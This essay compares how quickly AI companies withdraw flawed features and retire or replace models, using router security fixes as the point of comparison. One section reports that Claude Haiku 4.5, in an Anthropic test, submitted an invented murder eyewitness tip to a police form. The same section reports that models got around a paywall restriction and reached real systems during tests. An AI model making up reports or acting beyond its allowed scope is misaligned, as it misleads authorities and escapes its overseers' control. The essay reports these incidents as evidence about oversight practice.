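Removing the checkbox stopped people from listing more conversations, but OpenAI also had to get the existing ones out of search results. They soon disappeared from Google but still showed up in Bing and DuckDuckGo, according to a PCMag article reproduced in APH Networks' *After Backlash, ChatGPT Removes Option to Have Private Chats Indexed by Google*. PCMag attributed this to OpenAI's gradual rollout of the change. Another likely reason is that a search engine can keep listing a page until it next checks that page.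 OpenAI could switch off its own feature in a day or so, but it depended on other companies to remove the conversations from their search results.

### What a change of default can do

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024. The feature takes regular snapshots of a PC's screen and uses AI on the PC itself to make them searchable. Researchers soon found that someone without administrator access could get at any user's snapshots on a PC, and that Recall did little or nothing to remove sensitive information, according to Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems*. The snapshots could include passwords and banking details, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft backtracks on new Recall feature*.

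On 7 June, 18 days after the announcement, Microsoft said Recall would stay off unless the PC's owner turned it on. Owners would also have to enrol in Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system, and prove they were at the PC before viewing snapshots. On 13 June, five days before the planned release, Microsoft held Recall back from general customers so that volunteer testers could try it first, according to its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). It released Recall more widely in 2025.

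Having Recall off by default protected customers equally, whether or not they had heard of the criticism. Microsoft applied the same principle to workplaces, where IT staff could block snapshots but not turn them on for an employee.

No ordinary customer had Recall yet, so Microsoft, like the designers of HAWK, could easily change its plans without breaking anything people relied on. After a release, a new default normally protects only people who set up the product later. To protect existing users, the company also has to change the setting on machines already in use, which may override some users' deliberate choices.

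The ChatGPT checkbox was off by default, so people who ignored it were never at risk. The default didn't protect users who ticked the box without understanding what it did. OpenAI could help them only by explaining the option better or removing it.

### Ten weeks to find a false police tip

OpenAI noticed the fault about three days after releasing the GPT-4o update. Before the release, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, because its automated tests looked good and the small number of users who had tried the new version seemed to like it.

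OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and users' approval was a poor substitute because people tend to approve of a model that flatters them. The company's early view was that training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have helped cause the fault. Its trial also used similar ratings as one of its measures, so the update's popularity made the fault harder to recognise.

Anthropic took much longer to notice an incident in its own tests. On the night of 18 July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police form with an invented eyewitness account of a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026).

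Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites the local station 6abc. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), and published its account two days later. That was 83 days after the tip was sent, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of those days. The police said the tip had gone to spam and nobody had passed it on for investigation, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

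By 9 October, within 11 days of finding the tip, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other unwanted actions, such as getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the cases involved US government websites. The company considered the real-world impact minimal. The suspension may have made its tests less realistic, but it took nothing away from paying customers.

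Anthropic arguably had an earlier warning. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Those tests were connected to the internet by mistake, whereas the test that produced the false tip used real websites on purpose. Correcting the mistake did not require Anthropic to suspend every test with live access. Still, ten weeks before it announced the suspension, the company knew its models could do unwanted things to real systems.

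That earlier investigation shows that a company can easily overlook something in its own records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts, and staff didn't find a fourth incident, from January 2026, until August, when they were gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which its Claude model reviewed. The search found nothing else as severe. Anthropic found the false tip, which it considers much less serious, 19 days after publishing that result.

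Anthropic had the false tip in its own logs for ten weeks, whereas router makers in 2011 could not see what strangers were doing to their customers' networks.

### A year at Character.AI

In October 2024, the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI. The same day, the company introduced changes to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It kept open-ended chat for minors for another year.

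More families sued, and the US Federal Trade Commission began examining how the chatbots of seven companies, including Character.AI, affect children. Journalists kept finding disturbing characters on Character.AI's site. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that one, modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, had been used in more than 3,000 conversations and continued to flirt with a reporter after she told it she was a child.

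On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit that would shrink over the following weeks. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, also gives 25 November as the date of the change. The company therefore took about 12 months to decide on the change and 27 days to carry it out.

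The company could have blocked accounts registered to minors before the 27 days were up, since its temporary time limit already treated those accounts differently. There was some reason to give notice, though. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs, welcomed the change but criticised the company for not addressing how suddenly losing the characters would affect young people who had become emotionally dependent on them.

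The company explained its decision by citing questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The October 2024 restrictions could not have addressed that concern because they covered only the content of conversations. Similarly, the Wi-Fi Alliance had added a lockout to WPS but left the split PIN in place.

About 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users, or two million people, were minors. SiliconANGLE's prediction that they would all leave seems too strong, since the company was keeping other features for them, such as making videos and stories. The prospect of losing many of them could plausibly explain the year's delay, but the published record doesn't show that it did. The company may have believed for most of that year that its content controls were enough.

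### Grok's paying subscribers

xAI acted faster, under much heavier pressure, but at first only in part. In early January 2026 people were using its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. Grok's account then posted the results publicly on X, Elon Musk's social network. The researcher Genevieve Oh analysed the account's images over 24 hours and found that it was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The five other leading websites for such images averaged 79, according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*.

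The company at first treated the problem as an "isolated" lapse and said it was urgently fixing its safeguards, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). On 9 January it limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. This cut off most users and in theory made abusers easier to identify from their payment details.

A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that the change turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, pointed out that people can give false details and that the change placed no meaningful limits on the model. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whom users had targeted, said that many of the accounts doing so were already verified.

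Five days later, on 14 January, xAI announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). xAI would also block such images in places where they were illegal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*.

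Companies sometimes restrict a popular feature in less than a year. Grok's images were public, so a researcher could count them within a day, and authorities in several countries had already opened investigations. Character.AI's conversations were private, and outsiders learned about them mainly from families and reporters. These differences probably affected the speed of the two decisions at least as much as revenue did.

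### Did the limits work?

Journalists tested Grok's new limits much as Sean Gallagher had tested the WPS setting on his Linksys router. According to TechSpot, The Verge found that people in Britain could still use X's apps and websites to undress real women in photographs, although Britain was one of the places where xAI had promised to block such images.

In a larger test by Reuters, nine reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked it to put the people pictured in sexualised or humiliating poses. They often told it that the person had not consented. Grok produced the images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) between 14 and 16 January and in 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

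The fall from 82% to 67% doesn't show that xAI tightened the limits between the two tests. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a difference that large at least one time in ten. The 24 failed attempts are weak evidence that the safeguards were working. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven of them, while others ended in a generic error, no response, or a picture of somebody else. The testers of WPS routers had the same difficulty interpreting failed attempts.

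Grok's public account on X stopped posting sexualised images in large numbers, but the chatbot, which people could use in private, went on producing them. Anyone who watched only the public account would have concluded that the limits worked. Similarly, some routers may have stopped advertising WPS but still accepted a PIN.

The gap was technically avoidable. Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and none of them produced an image. xAI did not answer detailed questions about the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose to leave the chatbot less restricted or tried to restrict it and failed.

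Character.AI's ban is harder to check, because it depends on knowing how old each user is. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the company's planned age checks the day after the announcement. A guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users entered their own date of birth and could easily give a false one. The guide appears to predate the ban, and Character.AI had promised a new system for checking ages. Even so, some minors may have kept their access after the rule took effect on 25 November 2025.

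### Where hosting saves time

The next table divides each delay into its three parts. It leaves out Recall, which Microsoft changed before ordinary customers had it.

| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Switching off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update | 3 days from the start of release | Less than a day | About a day |
| Searchable conversations | Unknown | Unknown, probably short | A day or more, and longer in search engines |
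| Character.AI | Unknown | About 12 months | 27 days |
| Grok | Unknown | About two weeks at most, for the limit on all users | Incomplete after two weeks |
| Anthropic's live-website tests | 72 days from the false tip | 11 days at most | Within the same 11 days |

Companies can switch a feature off faster when they host it themselves. OpenAI's rollback took one day, far faster than anything in the WPS record. Even Cisco's fix for the RV110W router took 83 days.

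But the two longest delays in the table came before anyone tried to switch anything off. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip. Character.AI took about a year to decide whether a central part of its service was unsuitable for minors, more than four times as long as Cisco took to release that fix. The comparison is a little unfair to Character.AI, since Cisco was repairing an obvious security flaw.

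The cases fit the idea that companies hesitate longest before withdrawing features that bring in users or money. Character.AI risked losing up to a tenth of its users, and xAI's first limit did not apply to its subscribers. OpenAI withdrew a checkbox and an update that it could replace with the previous version, while Anthropic's suspension affected only its own tests.

Five cases can't show that money was the cause, because they also differ in other ways. A bad update is easier to recognise and undo than a harmful kind of conversation. Having no financial interest in a feature wouldn't have helped Anthropic notice the false tip any sooner. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a company can usually remove a feature it hosts within days of deciding to, but that the decision can take far longer.

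### The cases that nobody sees

The table includes only cases in which somebody complained in public or the company published an account, and the company then acted, so it is not a representative sample of flawed AI features. A feature that a company knows is flawed but quietly leaves in place has no withdrawal date and can't appear in the table.

This makes withdrawal look faster than it is. Suppose ten features have serious flaws, and companies remove five of them within a month and leave the other five running. Someone who looked only at the withdrawals would conclude that companies act within a month, although half the flawed features are still in use. NetRise's study of Pixie Dust avoided this problem because it looked for the flaw in routers' firmware, whether or not the maker had released a patch. Outsiders can't examine most hosted AI systems that way.

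Some quick repairs must be missing from the public record too. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. If staff had caught the update's sycophancy within hours, few people outside the company might ever have heard of it. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

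The companies with the longest recorded delays don't necessarily have the worst practices. Outsiders can measure Anthropic's 72-day delay only because the company searched its logs and told the police what it had found. Another company could run similar tests, never search its logs, and have no delay on record.

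## Why do old model versions stay in use?

Old versions of hosted models stay in use mainly because other companies have built products on them and the providers have promised those companies time to switch. A version becomes outdated when the provider releases a better one, even if nobody has found a flaw in the old one. Customers' software keeps calling the old version until somebody changes the software or the provider shuts that version down.

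### From release to shutdown

Developers use a hosted model through an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests. Each request includes a model name, which determines whether the developer switches to a newer version automatically. A name with a date in it, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, refers to a single snapshot. Other names are aliases, which the provider can redirect to a newer model. Google redirected the alias gemini-flash-latest twice in the first half of 2026, most recently to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Developers who used the alias got each new model without doing anything, while those who had named a particular version stayed on that version.

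Later the provider deprecates the version by announcing that it will be retired. The model still works, but the provider usually names a replacement and a shutdown date. Some providers then stop new customers from using the old version. Google Cloud, which sells Google's models to businesses, blocks new access a month before retirement. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, resells other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, new customers can't adopt a model due for retirement, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it.

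Requests to an Anthropic model start to fail on its shutdown date. Google has begun redirecting requests for some retired models to newer ones. This is the closest thing in AI to an automatic firmware update because it reaches customers who never read the notice, but their software then runs on a model they may not have tested. For example, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements. Some of these requests may still fail because the newer model doesn't accept all of the old one's settings.

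### How much notice customers get

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and at least three months for specialised variants and image models. It may retire preview models, which it offers for early testing, with as little as two weeks' notice. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for any publicly released model. Google's notice in 2026 ranged from more than three months to no advance notice in its change log.

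| Model | Notice | Shutdown or rerouting | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o snapshots | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 103 |
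| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 |
| Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 0 |

The three months' notice in the GPT-4o row is odd because it is half of what OpenAI promises for a generally available model. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it doesn't give a reason for this shutdown in its list. GPT-4.1 has the same two dates and has had much less criticism, so the short notice is weak evidence of a safety concern about GPT-4o.

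Anthropic now gives less notice before retiring a model. The five notices it gave between September 2024 and October 2025 ranged from 63 to 189 days, while all six since then have been between 60 and 62 days. The 2025 models that Anthropic has retired or scheduled for retirement last 12 to 15 months, counting from the date in the model's name. Claude Haiku 3, from March 2024, lasted 25 months.

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026, and 56 days later it was sending that model's traffic to a successor. On 18 September it told developers that the older Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice", but 45 days later it deprecated two of the three main ones.

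These periods are promises to customers, but a company can still withdraw a dangerous model sooner, as OpenAI's safety exception makes explicit. Otherwise, they set the normal pace of withdrawal. If a provider learns that an old version is somewhat less safe than the new one but doesn't consider the difference an emergency, customers can keep using the old version for months.

### Resellers keep their own calendars

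A provider's shutdown date applies only to platforms it runs or controls. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3 from its own API on 21 July 2025. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists the same model as available in Canada until 27 November 2026, 16 months later. AWS classed it as a legacy model there only 43 days before that date, although its general policy is to allow six months for models of that age.

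Sometimes a reseller stops offering a model before its developer does. In its June 2026 schedule, Microsoft planned to retire GPT-4o from its Azure cloud more than three months before OpenAI did, but GPT-5 about two months after. Customers who had fine-tuned GPT-4o on Azure (trained it further on their own examples) could keep using those copies until October 2027. OpenAI's own customers lose theirs on the day OpenAI retires the original model.

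Resellers also end models in both ways. AWS tells customers that it won't move them to a new model. On several plans, Microsoft automatically upgrades customers, one region at a time, when a version is retired.

A model's availability can differ even between Google's two services. The Gemini API was rerouting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash by 8 October 2026, but on 16 November Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed it among the models that could run in a newly launched discount tier. Finding out when a flawed version went out of use therefore requires checking every company that sold it, and sometimes every region.

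### Why a snapshot resembles old firmware

A customer who stays on a snapshot avoids unwanted changes but also misses improvements. If a provider trains a new model to respond better to people in distress, the improvement is in that model's weights, the numbers set during training, so a company that still calls the old snapshot doesn't get it. The owner of an old Linksys router was in the same position when Linksys added a lockout to the firmware of its newer products.

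The people affected are also in a similar position to router owners. Someone using a homework app or a shop's chat assistant usually can't see which model they are using, let alone which snapshot. The AI deployer, the company that offers the app, decides whether to upgrade. Router owners could at least replace the device in their house.

But unlike router makers, a provider of hosted models can end an old version on a set day, whether or not customers have prepared, or add safeguards around it without altering the model. It can add them because every request passes through its computers first. OpenAI added such safeguards briefly during the GPT-4o rollback of April 2025. In September 2025 it began testing a system that sends some emotionally sensitive ChatGPT messages to a different model, even if the user has chosen GPT-4o. By January 2026 it was also estimating users' ages in most markets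 to treat minors differently.

Safeguards of this kind can only stop problems they detect. A filter may catch a message about suicide but miss a model that agrees a little too readily with a user over several weeks, and most sycophancy is similarly subtle.

AI companies can shut down a model version for everyone, but they can also make exceptions, at least for customers who can pay. OpenAI may let developers reserve dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's provider. These exceptions are small compared with the advantage over router makers, who had no way to shut off old versions, but a published shutdown date doesn't prove that nobody is still running the model.

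### The two retirements of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users objected strongly, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing the model's final retirement that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

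Critics thought GPT-4o's warmth was the problem. According to VentureBeat, one of them, Terre, argued that the way OpenAI had trained the model on people's ratings made it especially prone to flattering users, mirroring their emotions and reinforcing their delusions. He considered these traits fundamentally unsafe, though they could look like care in the short term. He also saw the campaign to save the model as evidence, arguing that people resisted its retirement because it had become so good at pleasing them.

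The last step of that argument is weak. People also campaign to save products that are merely good, so we can't tell from a protest whether users have a harmful attachment or an ordinary preference. The lawsuits are more specific. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, which was then running on GPT-4o. In November, plaintiffs in seven more suits accused the company of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings about its sycophancy. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. These are allegations, but GPT-4o remained on sale for nearly six months after the first lawsuit alleging that it had contributed to a death.

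On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said it was doing so because newer models now had the qualities users had missed, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not mention the lawsuits or describe GPT-4o as unsafe, so we can't simply treat the removal date as the day OpenAI fixed a flaw.

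The 0.1% figure can also make GPT-4o's use look smaller than it was. It equals 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT on a given day. It is probably a share of all users, most of whom don't pay and could no longer choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty had access to it, the share among those users would be 2%. The figure also counts people on a single day, so it leaves out many people who used the model only once or twice a week.

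The users who objected had a reasonable case. They had built working habits around a particular model, and the company had taken it away once without warning. A setting labelled "warmth" doesn't necessarily reproduce the model they knew. Most of them were adults, and in the same announcement OpenAI endorsed "treating adults like adults". Abruptly losing GPT-4o might also hurt those who had come to depend on it emotionally, much as Meetali Jain had warned about teenagers on Character.AI. But a company that believes a model harms a small number of vulnerable people can't easily identify all of them, and if it keeps the model available to the users who want it most, those users may be the people at greatest risk.

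Leaving ChatGPT was also only one of several endings.

| Where people used GPT-4o | End date |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, first removal | August 2025, reversed within days for subscribers |
| ChatGPT, second removal | 13 February 2026 |
| OpenAI's API, the version that followed ChatGPT | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom assistants of business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
| Azure, standard versions | 1 October 2026, as scheduled that June |
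| OpenAI's API, two dated snapshots | 14 January 2027 |
| Azure, fine-tuned copies | 1 October 2027, as scheduled in June 2026 |

The April date comes from an OpenAI help page. On these schedules, some form of GPT-4o will stay in use for almost 26 months after OpenAI first tried to remove it from ChatGPT. Consumers, including the vulnerable people in the lawsuits, lost access early, while developers kept it much longer. Some developers may have built companion apps on it, and ChatGPT's age checks and message routing don't apply to those apps.

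### Why customers stay

The simplest reason is that switching models requires testing. A company that has checked its product with one model doesn't know how the product will behave with another, and a model that is better on average can still be worse at one company's task. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before they switch. For a company with one feature that already works, this testing is extra work with no visible benefit.

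Small customers may have no financial reason to switch. Suppose a company spends $100 a month on an old model and could get the same results from a new one for $5. If testing takes $2,000 in engineer time, the switch pays for itself after 21 months, and by then the new model may well have been retired too. A company that spends $10,000 a month and saves the same percentage recovers the $2,000 within a week. Old versions are therefore likely to last longest in small or neglected products, much as the servers that stayed vulnerable to Heartbleed were the ones nobody was looking after.

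Sometimes the new model lacks something the customer needs. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app asks Google which model to move to. The app's data had to be processed in Canada, but the recommended replacements ran only in the United States, the European Union or on a worldwide service. Google had said the old model would move to an extended-access programme on 20 October 2026. Google made a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, available in Canada on 9 November.

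Another customer, in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, had fine-tuned a model and ran it on large batches of requests. According to Google's documentation, fine-tuned versions of its newer models could not be used this way. The customer had also found that one of Google's services listed 20 October as the old model's retirement date, while the other listed no date. Google Cloud added fine-tuning for the natural successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, on 19 October, so a customer planning for retirement on 20 October would have had one day to retrain and test.

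Postponing retirement dates can discourage users from preparing for them. In April 2026 Google Cloud postponed the retirement of its Gemini 2.5 models to 16 October. Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* had previously listed 17 June for two of them. Anyone who had rushed to switch models by June had done so unnecessarily, and might reasonably wait next time.

Researchers need the same model to repeat a measurement, and Anthropic acknowledges that retirement takes away models they are using for ongoing and comparative studies. A replacement may not accept the same settings. For example, Anthropic's newer models reject requests that change the "temperature", which controls how much answers vary from one attempt to the next, and Google has deprecated the same setting.

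Retiring a model also has a drawback with no parallel in routers. Anthropic says it brings risks to safety and to "model welfare", meaning the interests that models themselves may have and that may matter. The company has committed to preserving models' weights for the long term and hopes eventually to make past models publicly available again. A model that is stored but out of service can't mislead anyone, and researchers could still study its faults if Anthropic gave them access. Storage looks like the best arrangement for a flawed version, because it keeps the value of having the model without the danger of leaving it on sale.

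### Why providers retire them

Each old version takes up computers that could run a new one. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases. Google also cited the need for capacity when it restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users in September 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* also cites the work of supporting, evaluating and monitoring every model on offer. If the same safety staff have to monitor more versions, they can watch each one less closely.

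Falling costs make old models look worse every month. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, after t months:

cost of the old model ÷ cost of a new model with the same score = 13^(t/12)

After OpenAI's six months of notice, the ratio is 3.6. After 14 months, a typical lifetime for one of Anthropic's recent models, it is about 20. These figures overstate the gap because they assume the old model costs as much to run as it did at the start, while providers also find cheaper ways to run existing models. An equal benchmark score also doesn't guarantee equal results on a customer's own task, but a factor of 20 leaves a lot of room for error.

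Providers can pass that pressure on to customers by raising prices. AWS warns customers of older models to expect higher charges, set by the model's provider, in the last months before retirement. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* lists the extended rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends and $30 per million that the model writes, double the original price. Router makers could not raise prices in this way, since an old router costs its owner nothing extra to keep.

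### How fast customers move

Which ChatGPT model people use seems to depend mostly on the default. By late January 2026, the vast majority of use had shifted to GPT-5.2, which was less than two months old, even though subscribers could still select GPT-4o.

Software that calls an API has no default in this sense, because its developer wrote a model's name into it. Moving to a new model probably takes longer there, and deadlines probably matter more. The providers' deprecation lists don't show whether this is true, because they give dates but not the number of customers who remained on each model. A shutdown date is only an upper limit on how long customers kept using a model. If two models each had six months of notice, one could have lost nearly all its users in the first week and the other in the last.

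AI companies know how much their old models are still used. Anthropic lets customers download a record of their use of each model, and it emails those still using one it plans to retire. Outsiders have less evidence than they had for WPS or Heartbleed, because they can't see which model a company's software is calling.

The emails also don't reach everyone affected. They go to the developer who holds the account, not to the people who use the app. Anthropic tells customers who use its models through a cloud platform to look up the dates that apply to them instead of waiting for an email.

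## What happens when a flawed AI component is already on other people's computers?

The maker can publish a better version but has to wait for other people to install it. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o for all ChatGPT users in about a day. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released in August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts the two releases and puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b at more than three million a month.

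### Why nobody can recall a download

A publisher who deletes a model's page only stops new downloads from that page. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that determined people can still get the model from anyone who has kept a copy or posted it elsewhere.

The publisher also loses the safeguards it could put around a hosted model. Casper and colleagues note that whoever runs a downloaded model can switch off any filters that came with it. Safe behaviour that the publisher trained into the weights is harder to remove, but enough further training can undo it. Some people download models to strip out the safeguards, whereas few router owners had reason to remove a lockout.

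The publisher of an open-weight model cannot see who is using it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests indirect methods, such as checking derived models that people host publicly or watching how people misuse similar hosted models. A publisher can also hide an identifying mark in the weights or in the text the model produces, but such marks are harder to preserve once other people can alter the model. The provider of a hosted model has a list of users to warn, but none of these methods gives the publisher one.

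This permanence also has benefits. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it indefinitely, and a researcher can repeat an experiment years later. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, the users who objected to losing it could have kept a copy. Casper and colleagues also list wider research and less concentrated power as advantages of open weights.

### How derived models inherit a flaw

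Many people who download a model fine-tune it and publish the result, which others may fine-tune again. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and found that 98,436 of them (90%) descended from 161 base models.

A flaw in one of those 161 could therefore reach hundreds or thousands of others. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so it can carry weaknesses over. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites an experiment in which inputs designed to make a base model misbehave worked better on models derived from it than inputs designed for unrelated models did. However, fine-tuning may also happen to correct a flaw.

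Repairs don't spread the same way. If the publisher releases a corrected base model, everyone who built on the old one has to repeat their fine-tuning and testing, and then their users have to switch. The WPS lockout had to pass down a similar chain.

People may not know that a warning applies to them. Hugging Face lets publishers name the base model they started from, but this is optional and nobody checks what they enter. Someone using a derived model with a new name could read about a flaw in the original without realizing that their model may have it too.

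### Old models that people keep downloading

None of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026 was published that year, according to a summary by theCUBE Research. One small model from years earlier, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts text into numbers for uses such as search, had about 1.55 billion downloads in that time.

That is more than seven million a day, far too many for each to be a person choosing a model. Most are probably automated systems that fetch the same files each time they start. The download count is therefore a poor measure of how many people use a model, but it does show that a lot of software still downloads the old one by name.

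Meta's Llama models show that people can keep adopting a model after its publisher stops supporting it. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes them as no longer updated or supported by Meta, yet still the most downloaded Western models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) puts their cumulative downloads at 323.7 million in September 2025 and 476 million the following March. People were also still building on Llama, which remained the base for about 10% of the derived models uploaded to Hugging Face.

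These totals are approximate. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report over 500 million downloads in 2025 for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 alone, more than *The ATOM Report* gives for the whole Llama family up to March 2026, so the two sources evidently count downloads differently.

Records of actual use are rarer. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined requests to companies that host open-weight models and found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was still in demand after its successors came out. A likely reason is that customers had already tested their products with it. But the study notes that a single snapshot can't prove that customers are slow to switch models.

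Old models such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 may suit their users well, but if someone finds a flaw in one, releasing a better model won't be enough to end its use.

### How long would it take to remove Chinese models?

John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, raised this question in a November 2026 report on companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China announced the report in *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), under a headline accusing China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

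Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarised the warning as saying that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), uses those figures to describe earlier technology, such as network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. The chairmen expect AI to follow the same pattern, but they write that replacing models derived from Chinese ones "can take months of work".

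The most specific evidence comes from the delivery company DoorDash, which had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. DoorDash was under investigation, so it had a reason to make switching sound easy. Even so, six months is more than twice as long as Cisco took to release its fix for the RV110W router.

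DoorDash knew which models it was running, but buyers of AI products may not. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. The chairmen proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, so that buyers could check. Such a list would be just as useful if the flawed model were American.

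DoorDash and the rental company Airbnb told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them. A developer that found a flaw would therefore have no customer record that would help it warn them. Airbnb was running its own versions of Alibaba's models on servers in the United States, where one helped handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

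The chairmen were arguing against Chinese technology in general, and their main concern was where the models came from. Critics in China saw the inquiry as political too. In August, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by Global Times, a state-run newspaper with its own side to defend, quoted Chinese industry experts who attributed the inquiry to fear of losing technological dominance and warned that it would raise costs for American companies. The estimate of six months for one model and almost no time for most others is more useful than either side's rhetoric, because it came from the company that would have to do the work.

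### Pickle, a file format that can run code

Some flaws lie in the file that stores a model rather than in how the model answers. Most AI software uses Python, a programming language with a built-in format called pickle for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and those instructions can make the computer run other code, so opening a stranger's model can run the stranger's code. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) dates the public warnings about this to 2011, the year of the WPS disclosure.

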